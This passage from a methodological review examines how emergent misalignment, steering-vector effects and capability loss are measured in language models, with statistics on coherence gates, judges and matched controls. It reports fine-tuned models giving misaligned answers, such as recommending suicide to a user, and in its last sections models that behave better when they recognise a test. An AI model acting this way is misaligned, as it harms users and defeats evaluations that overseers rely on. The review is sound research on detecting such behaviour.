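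Results on ability are also mixed for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Gupta and colleagues note that Betley's group reported little loss on certain standard benchmarks. Accuracy on TruthfulQA did fall, to 47.4% according to Dubiński and colleagues, but a model could lose points there by lying as well as by losing knowledge. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 94% to 78%.

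Graham and colleagues also found a kind of damage that a coherence gate can't detect. They asked each model the same question 20 times, for 175 questions, and had a judge group the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at once. If a fraction p_k of the answers falls into group k, the spread of positions is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty answers that split evenly between two positions give H = 0.69 and e^H = 2. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89, or about 2.4. When the researchers asked it who it was, its answers divided into five incompatible identities.

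Each of those answers might pass a coherence gate, which scores one answer at a time. The harmful answers are still harmful, but the contradictions are some evidence against the claim that fine-tuning gave the model a single, stable persona. Loss of mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the contradictions. When Graham and colleagues added written reasoning to the insecure-code training data, GSM8K accuracy was 93%, almost as high as in the original model, but the spread fell by only 0.27, to about 0.62, or nearly two positions per question.

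The clearest case of damage that looks like misalignment is in an appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of human-written answers and code, some faulty and some good. Misalignment and incoherence rose together, sometimes within 5 to 10 training steps, and the faulty datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the good ones. When the researchers excluded models that gave too many incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for all the datasets.

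Wang and colleagues' usual scoring already replaces incoherent answers with new ones, so gibberish can't have raised the misalignment scores. Evidently, a partly broken model can also give coherent answers that are misaligned. Filtering out individual incoherent answers does not remove this effect, but limiting how incoherent the model may be overall did remove it here. Wang and colleagues think this effect is probably distinct from the misalignment that bad advice causes. For their reinforcement-learning experiments, they used the last saved version of each model with less than 5% incoherence and still found substantial misalignment in many domains.

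### A baseline from harmless but unusual data

Gupta and colleagues' baseline, described in the first section, used two innocuous datasets, one of 5,000 examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of 200 ordinary answers with a scatological theme. The resulting rates were 5.88% and 4.52%, both higher than the 4.01% they cite from *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment* (Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) for training on explicitly misaligned code.

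But Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the original Llama gives misaligned answers under the same judge, so we can't tell how much of the 5.88% the fine-tuning caused. They also say their results don't distinguish guardrail erosion from lost ability or a new persona. Harmless data could conceivably create a persona too, since a taste for what most people dislike might generalise into contrariness.

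These rates seem to conflict with those of the controls in the other studies, which stayed near zero, possibly because those controls used good answers of the kind a model would normally give, while Gupta and colleagues chose data that was harmless but odd. Bad advice is both harmful and odd, so a control with normal answers shows that the content of the answers matters but can't show whether the effect comes from their being harmful or odd. A study of bad advice would ideally have both kinds of control.

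The starting model also matters. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% for misalignment before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on benign human-written data raised this score as much as threefold while the model stayed coherent. Most of the bad answers fell into the same few types as before, such as recommending suicide to a user with an ordinary problem. Training on bad advice, by contrast, produced the broad pattern seen in the safety-trained model.

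### How a coherence gate can bias a comparison

A coherence gate discards answers that are not coherent enough. Because fine-tuning has also changed how coherent the answers are, discarding some of them can distort the misalignment rate among those that remain.

The aesthetic experiment shows how much uncertainty this can leave. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,200 answers, 150 to each of eight questions. The gate removed 282 answers, and 54 of the remaining 918 were misaligned. That is 5.88% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers. If all 282 removed answers were also misaligned, the overall rate would be 28% (336 of 1,200).

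The true figure is probably much closer to 4.5%, because most incoherent text is too confused to express a harmful view. But the judge's instructions describe an answer with a coherence score of 50 as one that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused", so some answers just below the threshold could be readable and harmful. For the scatological data, where 1,039 answers passed and 47 were misaligned, the same calculation gives a range from 3.9% to 17.3%. The ranges overlap too much to tell from the gated rates alone which dataset did more harm.

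A gate can also create a difference between two models where none exists. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about money and 100 about hobbies, once each. All its answers are coherent, and 20 of the money answers are misaligned, so the misalignment rate is 10%. Fine-tuning then garbles 80 of the hobby answers and changes nothing else. The gated rate rises to 20 out of 120, or 16.7%. If fine-tuning instead garbles 80 of the money answers, including 16 of the 20 misaligned ones, the gated rate falls to 4 out of 120, or 3.3%.

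This bias disappears in the example if the researcher compares the two models only on questions that both answered coherently. In the first case, the original model also gave 20 misaligned answers to the 120 remaining questions, so the comparison correctly shows no change. Domingues and colleagues ran this check on EMERGE by recalculating every shift using only the items for which both the original and the fine-tuned model had a usable score. The recalculated shifts correlated with the main results at 1.00 across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour.

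A changing set of questions is therefore unlikely to have produced their overall pattern. A perfect correlation doesn't prove that the shifts stayed the same size, since it would also appear if they all shrank by the same proportion. The check also can't show what the model would have said where its answers were incoherent.

The definition of coherence can also affect a comparison. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment in models trained on subtly incorrect advice than in models trained on obviously incorrect advice. Their rubric counts satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and the models trained on obviously incorrect advice gave more of those, so the rubric may explain some of the difference.

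### Judges and thresholds

Gupta and colleagues also scored the same answers in several ways. They varied the judge and whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. They also compared the judge's most likely score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if a judge gives a score of 30 a 60% probability and a score of 40 a 40% probability, the most likely score is 30 and the weighted average is 34.

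| Training data | Judge and method | Misaligned if 30 counts | Misaligned if 30 does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | GPT-4o mini, single score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| Aesthetic | GPT-4o mini, weighted | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Aesthetic | GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini, single score | 6.78% | 3.15% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini, weighted | 4.52% | 4.52% |
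| Scatological | GPT-5 mini, single score | 7.18% | 5.18% |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini, single score | 42.00% | 26.87% |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini, weighted | 32.71% | 32.71% |

The rate for the aesthetic data ranges from 3.7% to 12.9%. Much of this variation occurs because judges often give round scores, so many answers fall exactly on the boundary of 30. Weighted scores avoid this problem because they rarely land on the boundary, but they don't remove the difference between judges. Gupta and colleagues also could not calculate them for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI's interface does not provide the necessary probabilities.

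The wording of the judge's instructions may also raise rates. The standard alignment prompt begins with the researcher's worry that the model might be harmful and ends with a request not to miss any harmful cases. Gupta and colleagues consider such phrases leading but did not measure how much these particular ones affect the rates.

Comparisons within one study can be more reliable than the rates themselves. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results with 15 combinations of coherence and misalignment thresholds. The ranking of the eight models changed by at most one swap between neighbours, and their two judges produced the same ranking. Judge sensitivity is therefore a good reason to distrust a comparison between a 4% rate in one paper and a 6% rate in another, but a much weaker reason to doubt a large gap between a fine-tuned model and its control when the same judge scored both.

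### Answers that repeat the training material

A coherent, harmful answer may still be only the behaviour the model learned in training. A model trained to write insecure code will probably also write malware on request, and one trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. EMERGE therefore sorts its test prompts into 15 subject areas and leaves out those that match the area of the training data. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, it drops that behaviour for that dataset. Where a dataset directly teaches one of the eight behaviours, such as sycophancy, Domingues and colleagues report that behaviour separately.

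This filter removes prompts, so training material can still appear in answers to unrelated questions. Graham and colleagues describe a GPT-4.1 model trained on harmless personal facts that together match Hitler's biography. Earlier work reported that the model adopts a Hitler persona. It often describes itself as Germany's chancellor, but it is just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users ask who *they* are. Graham and colleagues conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in almost any context and does not have a coherent persona.

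When Dubiński and colleagues tested the educational models with the special wording, they excluded answers that contained code, so the 7.1% rate can't come from the models writing more insecure programs.

The eight original questions can also miss changes that a broader test detects. In the EMERGE experiments, the eight open-weight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions after training on insecure code, but the benchmark's own items showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Each model had only one training run on each dataset, at a low learning rate, so stronger training might also have produced misaligned answers to the original questions.

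## Capability benchmarks and fluency measures: what they catch and miss

To argue against general damage, researchers usually show that a benchmark score hardly changed or that the model still writes well. Most of this evidence comes from five measures, each of which detects some kinds of damage but can stay almost unchanged under others.

### What each measure requires of the model

MMLU detects lost knowledge but can miss a lost ability to write coherent passages, because its questions require only a single-letter answer. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct letter a higher probability than each of the other three. That probability can fall from 90% to 30% without affecting the score, as long as the other letters each stay below 30%. Longer outputs also give a damaged model more chances to fail. If damage gave a model a 0.5% chance of losing coherence at each token, it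 would spoil about one in 200 single-letter answers but about 78% of 300-token replies.

GSM8K problems need several steps of written arithmetic, and an early mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so the benchmark is sensitive to small losses of reliability. But it can miss inconsistency. One of Graham and colleagues' insecure-code models did well on these problems but contradicted itself elsewhere.

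Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token given the earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. When perplexity is measured on ordinary text, the model predicts each token from a passage that a person wrote. A model that falls into loops when it continues its own output may still do well, because it never has to build on its own mistakes. Averaging also dilutes damage to a single topic. If the prediction error, −log p, rises by 2 on 1% of the tokens, perplexity rises by only about 2%. When the original model scores the altered model's replies instead, as in *BLUR*, repetitive replies can score well.

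N-gram entropy measures repetition directly. It is common in model editing, where researchers change individual facts in a model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME, which can make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, and used n-gram entropy to check the edited model's writing. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. If f(g) is the share of a text's n-grams that are g, the entropy is

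Hₙ = −Σ f(g) log₂ f(g).

The fluency score combines the entropies for sequences of two and three. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), a later editing paper, writes it as

fluency = (2/3) H₂ + (4/3) H₃.

A reply that repeats one word 100 times has an entropy score of zero, while a reply of 100 different words scores about 13.2. Shuffling those different words doesn't change the score, so entropy detects loops but not word salad. Human raters in the ROME study noticed a loss of fluency that the entropy score did not show. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) instead counts repeated sequences of one to four tokens, a measure with much the same weakness.

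An LLM judge that scores coherence reads the whole reply, so it can detect loops and word salad. The main problem it misses is lost knowledge. For example, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100.

Unusual style may also lower the score. Izawa and colleagues treat 80 as the level at which text is coherent enough, yet one of their sample replies, from an unsteered model instructed to be funny about recycling, scored 78.3. They also noticed that low-scoring replies often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks. Three human raters agreed with the judge on 91.7% of coherence comparisons, but every comparison paired a reply that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. Those pairs are easy to tell apart, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how well the judge scores replies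 near a threshold of 50 or 80.

### Coherence can collapse while MMLU holds

Izawa and colleagues compared several of these measures on the same steered models. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and increased the strength step by step. Coherence fell in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when they steered towards a persona.

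For every persona except hallucination, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the replies incoherent. One of Qwen's humorous replies about recycling scored 86.9 for humour but 10.7 for coherence, and it ended in a string of "like" and "no". Researchers who measured only humour and MMLU accuracy would have concluded that the steering worked without damaging the model.

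The original model scored the perplexity of the steered model's replies. In Llama, perplexity rose roughly where coherence fell. In Qwen, it rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower steering strengths.

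MMLU scores may have stayed stable partly because of how the researchers steered the model. In the persona tests, they added the vector at every token of the reply. If they did the same on MMLU, the vector acted only on a very short answer. In a long reply, it acted hundreds of times, and each disturbed token became part of the context for the next. The MMLU result would then show that the model could still pick the right letter under brief steering, which is a much weaker claim than saying its abilities survived in normal use.

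Which way of steering did less harm also depended on the measure, so researchers who each picked a single measure in advance could have reached opposite conclusions. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in each model that strongly influence persona, and steering only those heads gave the best trade-off between persona and coherence in 20 of 24 conditions. When they amplified the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, this method did best on perplexity, but the usual approach of steering the running sum of all the layers' outputs sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less.

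### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Even a well-chosen benchmark can miss damage if it has too few questions. Suppose a model scores about 60%. On n questions, the standard error of that score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n),

or 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions. If a researcher tests the original and altered models on two independent samples of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 10 points either way. A true loss of 5 points would come out as statistically significant only about one time in six. With 1,500 questions in each sample, the interval extends about 3.5 points either way, and the same loss would be significant about 80% of the time.

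A paired comparison does better with the same number of questions. The researcher gives both models identical questions, and those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If b answers change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the altered model loses 14 correct answers and gains 6 on a 200-question benchmark. Its accuracy has fallen by 4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 0.3. Testing the two models on independent samples of questions would have given an interval more than twice as wide. But even the narrower, paired interval includes zero, so a paper could truthfully report no significant drop when the model may have lost 8 points.

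A claim that ability survived needs a test against a stated margin. The researcher sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 3 points, and claims that ability survived only if every loss in the confidence interval is smaller than that. The example above fails because its interval includes losses well beyond 3 points. If a model instead loses 60 correct answers and gains 36 on a 1,500-question benchmark, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a loss of 0.3. The model passes, even though the drop is statistically significant. This test also gives the researcher a reason to use enough questions, because a small sample makes the margin harder to meet, whereas it makes "no significant drop" easier to report.

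### Steering within a capability budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) uses such margins to choose the steering strength. The study covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and acceptance of correction, in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj built a vector from contrasting examples and picked the layer where steering had the largest effect.

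Raj then tried a range of strengths in both directions. At each one, he compared the steered and unsteered models on the same 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). He set limits on the loss of accuracy of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength qualified if the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. Raj chose the qualifying strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or left the model unsteered if no strength was both useful and within the limit.

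Like the comparison of unlearning methods at equal retention, this procedure limits the damage before comparing the intended effects. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new data. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction, with a lower confidence bound above zero, and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 possible settings for each budget.

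| Loss allowed | Settings that steered the model | Survived on new data | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 passed the benchmarks again on new questions. A researcher who had checked ability only on the questions used to choose the strength would have claimed that ability was preserved in 15 settings where the new questions did not support that claim.

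The failures don't show that all 15 settings reduced accuracy by more than a point. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many answers gained as lost. Accuracy is unchanged, but the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting fails a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that cautious confidence bounds may partly explain the low survival rate. Selection probably contributed too, because choosing the strongest setting that qualifies favours settings that qualified by luck.

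The benchmark that came closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 but often HellaSwag for the other three models, so a study that checked only MMLU would have accepted some strengths that Raj rejected.

Raj also measured abilities that had not been used to choose the steering strength. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63%. Stronger steering generally raised perplexity more (rank correlation 0.82). The models lost a good deal of their ability to work through a problem, even though their scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks stayed roughly within the budget. Multi-step deception depends on that kind of ability, so a drop in deception at these settings could still come from damage to the model.

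The confidence interval for the GSM8K drop excluded zero in 14 of the 56 settings. But Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions. If steering changed the outcome on a quarter of them, a paired interval would extend about 12 points either way, wide enough to include zero even when accuracy has fallen by 10 points. The other 42 results are therefore poor evidence that those settings were harmless. The average loss across settings is better evidence of damage than any single result, but it is less certain than an average from 56 separate samples would be, because every setting used the same 64 questions.

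Raj also found problems in free writing. The models answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again at the 3-point budget, and an LLM judge scored the behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered towards it. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction. The increase is small, but general damage would produce this pattern of a rise in both directions.

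Multiple-choice tests cannot reveal when a model fails to finish its replies. Raj grouped replies in threes, with one steered in each direction and one unsteered. In 12 of the 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1, at least one reply was still running after 4,096 tokens. Raj dropped these groups before judging, which works like a coherence gate and could make the steered models look less degraded than they were. The steering vectors still clearly outperformed matched control directions, so they had a specific effect but also degraded the model generally.

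### What a single combined score hides

Several measures give a fuller picture, but they are awkward to rank methods by, and some benchmarks therefore combine them. In the AxBench benchmark for steering, an LLM judge gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. They cover how well the reply incorporates the target concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combine the ratings with a harmonic mean:

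score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. This is a sensible way to stop a method from scoring well on one quality alone. With an ordinary average, a fluent and relevant reply that ignored the concept would score 1.33 out of 2, and gibberish full of words related to the concept could score 0.67.

Both replies score zero, however, so it's impossible to tell from a low score whether steering had no effect or broke the model. Less extreme scores are also ambiguous, since a reply with two ratings of 2 and one of 1 scores 1.5 whether the 1 is for concept, relevance or fluency.

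For SteerScope, Yang and colleagues measured how much each method improved the combined score on English prompts and how much of that improvement remained in the four other languages. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference of averages and FLAS kept similar shares of their improvement. FLAS trains a separate network to determine how to change the activations for each concept.

| Measure | Difference of averages | FLAS |
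|---|---|---|
| Share of improvement kept | 46% | 43% |
| Gain in concept, English | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| Gain in concept, other languages | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Loss of relevance, English | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Loss of relevance, other languages | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Loss of fluency, English | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Loss of fluency, other languages | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The difference of averages kept its effect on the concept but did more damage outside English. FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept and did slightly less damage to relevance. From 46% and 43% alone, a reader would reasonably assume the methods had failed in the same way.

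None of the three ratings in the combined score measures knowledge, reasoning or safety, and the AxBench instructions tell the judge to disregard coherence and informativeness when rating fluency. Yang and colleagues found that some recent steering methods, including A-PSR, beat prompting on this score but no longer did once 11 side effects were counted.

Their average of 11 side effects has the same weakness. On the larger Gemma model, A-PSR had an average loss of 0.12, where 1 is the full range of a measure. Every measure could have fallen by 12% of its range, or two could have fallen by 66% while the other nine stayed the same. Yang and colleagues report that methods rank differently on different side effects, so they also publish the separate results.

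The score should depend on the question. Wu and colleagues tried each steering strength on half of their instructions, chose the one with the best combined score, and reported its score on the other half. That is fair for comparing methods as tools, since a user wants a good balance of all three qualities. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, also uses the combined score to choose a strength. But to test whether a feature inside the model has the right label, it uses the concept rating alone, because the combined score also reflects the model's general abilities. To find out whether damage caused a change in behaviour, a researcher needs all three ratings separately, at the strength that produced the change.

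## Control interventions of equal strength

Benchmarks and fluency measures show how much an intervention damaged a model, but not whether the damage changed the target behaviour. A matched control tests this more directly by showing how much of the effect remains without the intended content.

In a steering experiment, researchers can easily use the same layer, prompts, judge and steered tokens for the test and control vectors, but they more often forget to match the amount of searching. Suppose a researcher tries five vectors and reports the one with the largest effect. If none of the five differs from a random vector, each has a 5% chance of scoring above the 95th percentile of the random controls, and there is about a 23% chance that at least one will. A fair comparison would therefore use the largest effect from a set of five controls.

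Matching the strength itself is harder. For ablation, researchers usually remove an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the model, and for fine-tuning they train on harmless data. They have more precise ways to match the strength of steering.

### Why equal length does not mean equal disruption

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. But vectors of equal length can degrade the model by different amounts, because its later layers respond strongly to changes along some directions and hardly at all to changes along others.

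In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues match their controls by KL divergence instead, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. If the unsteered model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the steered model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and about 0.1 if steering turns an even choice between two tokens into roughly 71:29. Luo and colleagues measure it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. They adjust the coefficient of every vector, real or control, until the average divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour scores.

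For small pushes, they give the approximation

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where c is the coefficient, v is the direction, and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small push in each direction. The formula resembles the collateral damage formula in the section on steering, but F measures changes in the model's output instead of changes to its internal concepts.

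For example, two directions of length one might have vᵀFv equal to 0.2 and 0.002. With a coefficient of 1, their KL divergences are 0.1 and 0.001, so the first disrupts the output a hundred times as much by this measure. The second would need a coefficient of 10 to match it. If the first is the real steering vector and the second is its random control, the real vector could look special only because the control was too weak. If the roles were reversed, a control of equal length would be too strong.

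Matching the KL divergence leaves one thing free to vary, which is how much of the disruption goes into the target behaviour. The approximate change in a behaviour score s is

Δs ≈ √(2 KL) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv),

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. At a fixed KL divergence, a vector changes the score more if it points further along ∇s for the amount of general disruption it causes. This is close to what researchers usually mean when they call a steering vector specific.

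Matching interventions by KL divergence equates their strength only for the prompts and length of text used to measure it. A vector that scrambles the model's output on biology but leaves neutral text alone would have a low KL divergence on neutral prompts. The researcher would then give it a large coefficient to match the controls, and it could easily have a larger effect than controls that spread their disruption more evenly. This would show that the effect is limited to certain topics, but the vector might still work by damaging the model on those topics.

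### Controls that keep part of the real vector

Random directions are a lenient control because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. The cosine between them, which is 0 at exact right angles and 1 when they point the same way, typically differs from zero by about 1/√d in a space with d dimensions. With 5,000 dimensions, that is 0.014. Luo and colleagues measured the same figure for their random controls in the open-weight model Qwen3-14B.

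Real steering vectors, however, come from the model's own activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. Luo and colleagues therefore added a second control, drawing random directions from the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. These directions overlap with the real vector far more than those in the first control, with cosines typically about 0.34 in magnitude.

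A third control reuses the pairs of examples from which the researcher built the vector. Before averaging the differences in activations, the researcher reverses each pair's difference with probability one half, which is equivalent to swapping the pair's labels. The resulting vector comes from the same texts and procedure, but the labels are random.

Shuffling the labels can leave much of the original direction intact. If all the differences were identical, reversing some of them would shorten the average but keep it on the same line as the real vector. Scaling it back up to full strength would then produce either the real vector or its exact opposite. In practice, the differences vary, but the more they have in common, the more closely a shuffled vector tends to line up with the real one or its opposite.

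Luo and colleagues estimate the typical size of this overlap as

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the real vector and rms is the root mean square. If all the differences are identical, A is 1. For the vector they studied most closely, A was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't reliably reduce the overlap, because the shuffled average gets shorter at the same rate as its component along the real vector. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, although all of the models were related versions of Qwen.

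### An anti-sycophancy vector against 960 controls

Luo and colleagues built an anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of examples and compared it with 320 controls of each kind, all matched for KL divergence. The behaviour score is the difference between the model's logits for two possible answers. The real vector raised this score by 4.23 on average.

To calculate a p-value, they count the controls that do at least as well as the real vector, add one, and divide by the number of controls plus one. They then correct for having tested three kinds of control and compare the result with a threshold of 0.01, set in advance. With only 100 controls of each kind, even a vector that beat them all would miss this threshold, because its corrected p-value would be 3/101, or about 0.03.

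| Control | 95th percentile of its effect | Controls that matched or beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real vector's average effect therefore beat the random and subspace controls, but not the sign-randomized ones at the chosen threshold. This failure is only weak evidence against the vector, because the four controls out of 320 that did better were near-copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. They don't show that an unrelated disturbance would have worked as well. Luo and colleagues note that the overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value but does limit what the comparison can distinguish.

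The random controls raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction tended to make it look less sycophantic in this experiment. If the score responded linearly, random directions would raise it as often as they lowered it, and the average would be about zero.

Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 is too simple a way to estimate the real vector's specific effect. If any intervention of the same strength raised the score by a fixed 1.12, the real vector's exact opposite should have lowered the score by much less than it did (3.90).

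When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the real vector, those with cosines near 0.3 had 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Many different directions can thus reduce sycophancy in this model. The real vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with the direction that raises the score fastest, which helps explain why it wasn't unique. These results support the claim that direction matters, but they give little support to the idea that this vector is the single sycophancy direction.

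The study also required the effect to hold on the test items that benefited least. The real vector failed this test when compared with each of the three kinds of control, but Luo and colleagues had not established how often the test would detect a genuine effect.

A vector that makes a model continue English text in French did pass the whole procedure, against all three kinds of control, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That experiment used balanced coin flips, which reversed eight of every 16 differences. This should reduce the overlap with the real vector, since identical differences would cancel out completely. None of the passes survived a cautious allowance for small departures from the statistical assumptions behind the shuffling.

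### Why Raj's controls stayed near zero

Using similar controls, Raj reached a more favourable conclusion about steering. He tested the 109 different settings that met his capability budgets, each against 20 random directions of equal length, 20 label-shuffled directions and 20 random directions matched for KL divergence. He did the KL matching on 48 prompts about the six behaviours he wasn't steering. The real vectors changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. The average for each kind of control was between 0.001 and 0.003, calculated from his figures for each model.

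The contrast with SteerCheck is partly because the two studies summarise their controls differently. A label-shuffled vector is as likely to point away from the real vector as towards it. If half the shuffled vectors changed the probability by 0.1 in the intended direction and half by 0.1 in the opposite direction, their average effect would be zero, even though half worked almost as well as the real one. Luo and colleagues instead counted how many individual controls did at least as well as the real vector, so opposite effects couldn't cancel out.

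Raj's averages can also hide a non-specific effect on the target behaviour. Some of his settings aim to increase a behaviour and others to decrease it, and he counts a change as positive if it goes the intended way. If any disturbance raised the probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.05, that would count as +0.05 when the aim is to increase sycophancy and −0.05 when the aim is to decrease it, and the two would cancel in the average. Luo and colleagues steered the behaviour only one way in their main comparison, so the effect of random directions was visible there.

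Raj also compared each real vector with the 97.5th percentile of its own 20 controls. The real vectors exceeded that threshold at about 96% of the settings when the controls were random directions of equal length, 84% when they were KL-matched directions and 72.5% when they were label-shuffled ones (again calculated from his figures for each model). With 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile usually lies between the two highest results, so one or two controls with high results are enough for the real vector to fall below it.

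Some shuffled controls probably did well because they resembled the real vector. In SteerCheck, 4.7% of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine of at least 0.9 with it. If the same rate applied to the controls for Raj's vectors, each set of 20 had a 62% chance of containing at least one near-copy. He doesn't report the cosines, so this is a guess. His percentiles still show that most of his vectors had more effect than an arbitrary vector of equal length, and usually more than one of equal KL divergence. Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive because 20 controls are too few for a proper significance test.

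The KL matching was also less complete in Mistral, where Raj found a suitable coefficient for only 82% of the attempted controls, compared with over 99% in his other three models. The Mistral comparison therefore leaves out the random directions he could not match, which may have behaved differently from the rest.

### Beating the controls with the wrong content

A steering vector can have a larger effect than any control and still not do what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. Steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. Those vectors seem to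 have made the models contradict the user whether or not the user was wrong.

The result also depended on what the researchers measured. When three people rated the models' written answers, steered DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse when users were right. Qwen improved by less than two points, which could easily be chance.

Steering with vectors for a rival concept can show that an effect is not specific to the concept being studied. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy. Both raised the model's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested, by similar amounts. Someone who compared the scheming features only with random directions might have concluded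 that scheming in particular makes a model alert to tests. The experimenters did not report settings at which more than 10% of the model's code was invalid, so severe breakdown is unlikely to explain the similarity. The two sets of features may overlap in content, or many directions may raise evaluation awareness in this model.

### Steering Claude against recognising tests

The choice of control has mattered most in experiments on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Developers have therefore tried to suppress that recognition with steering to see whether misconduct increases.

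Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found that the model had become increasingly aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also became active more often. When the researchers steered along these features, and along contrasts such as one between a fictional and a real scenario, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test.

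The rise in misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, described in the first section, came from steering with a vector that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation. Anthropic reports, in the system card passage quoted in Ivanov's thread, that suppressing this representation also made the model mention evaluations less. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both misaligned behaviour and mentions of evaluations.

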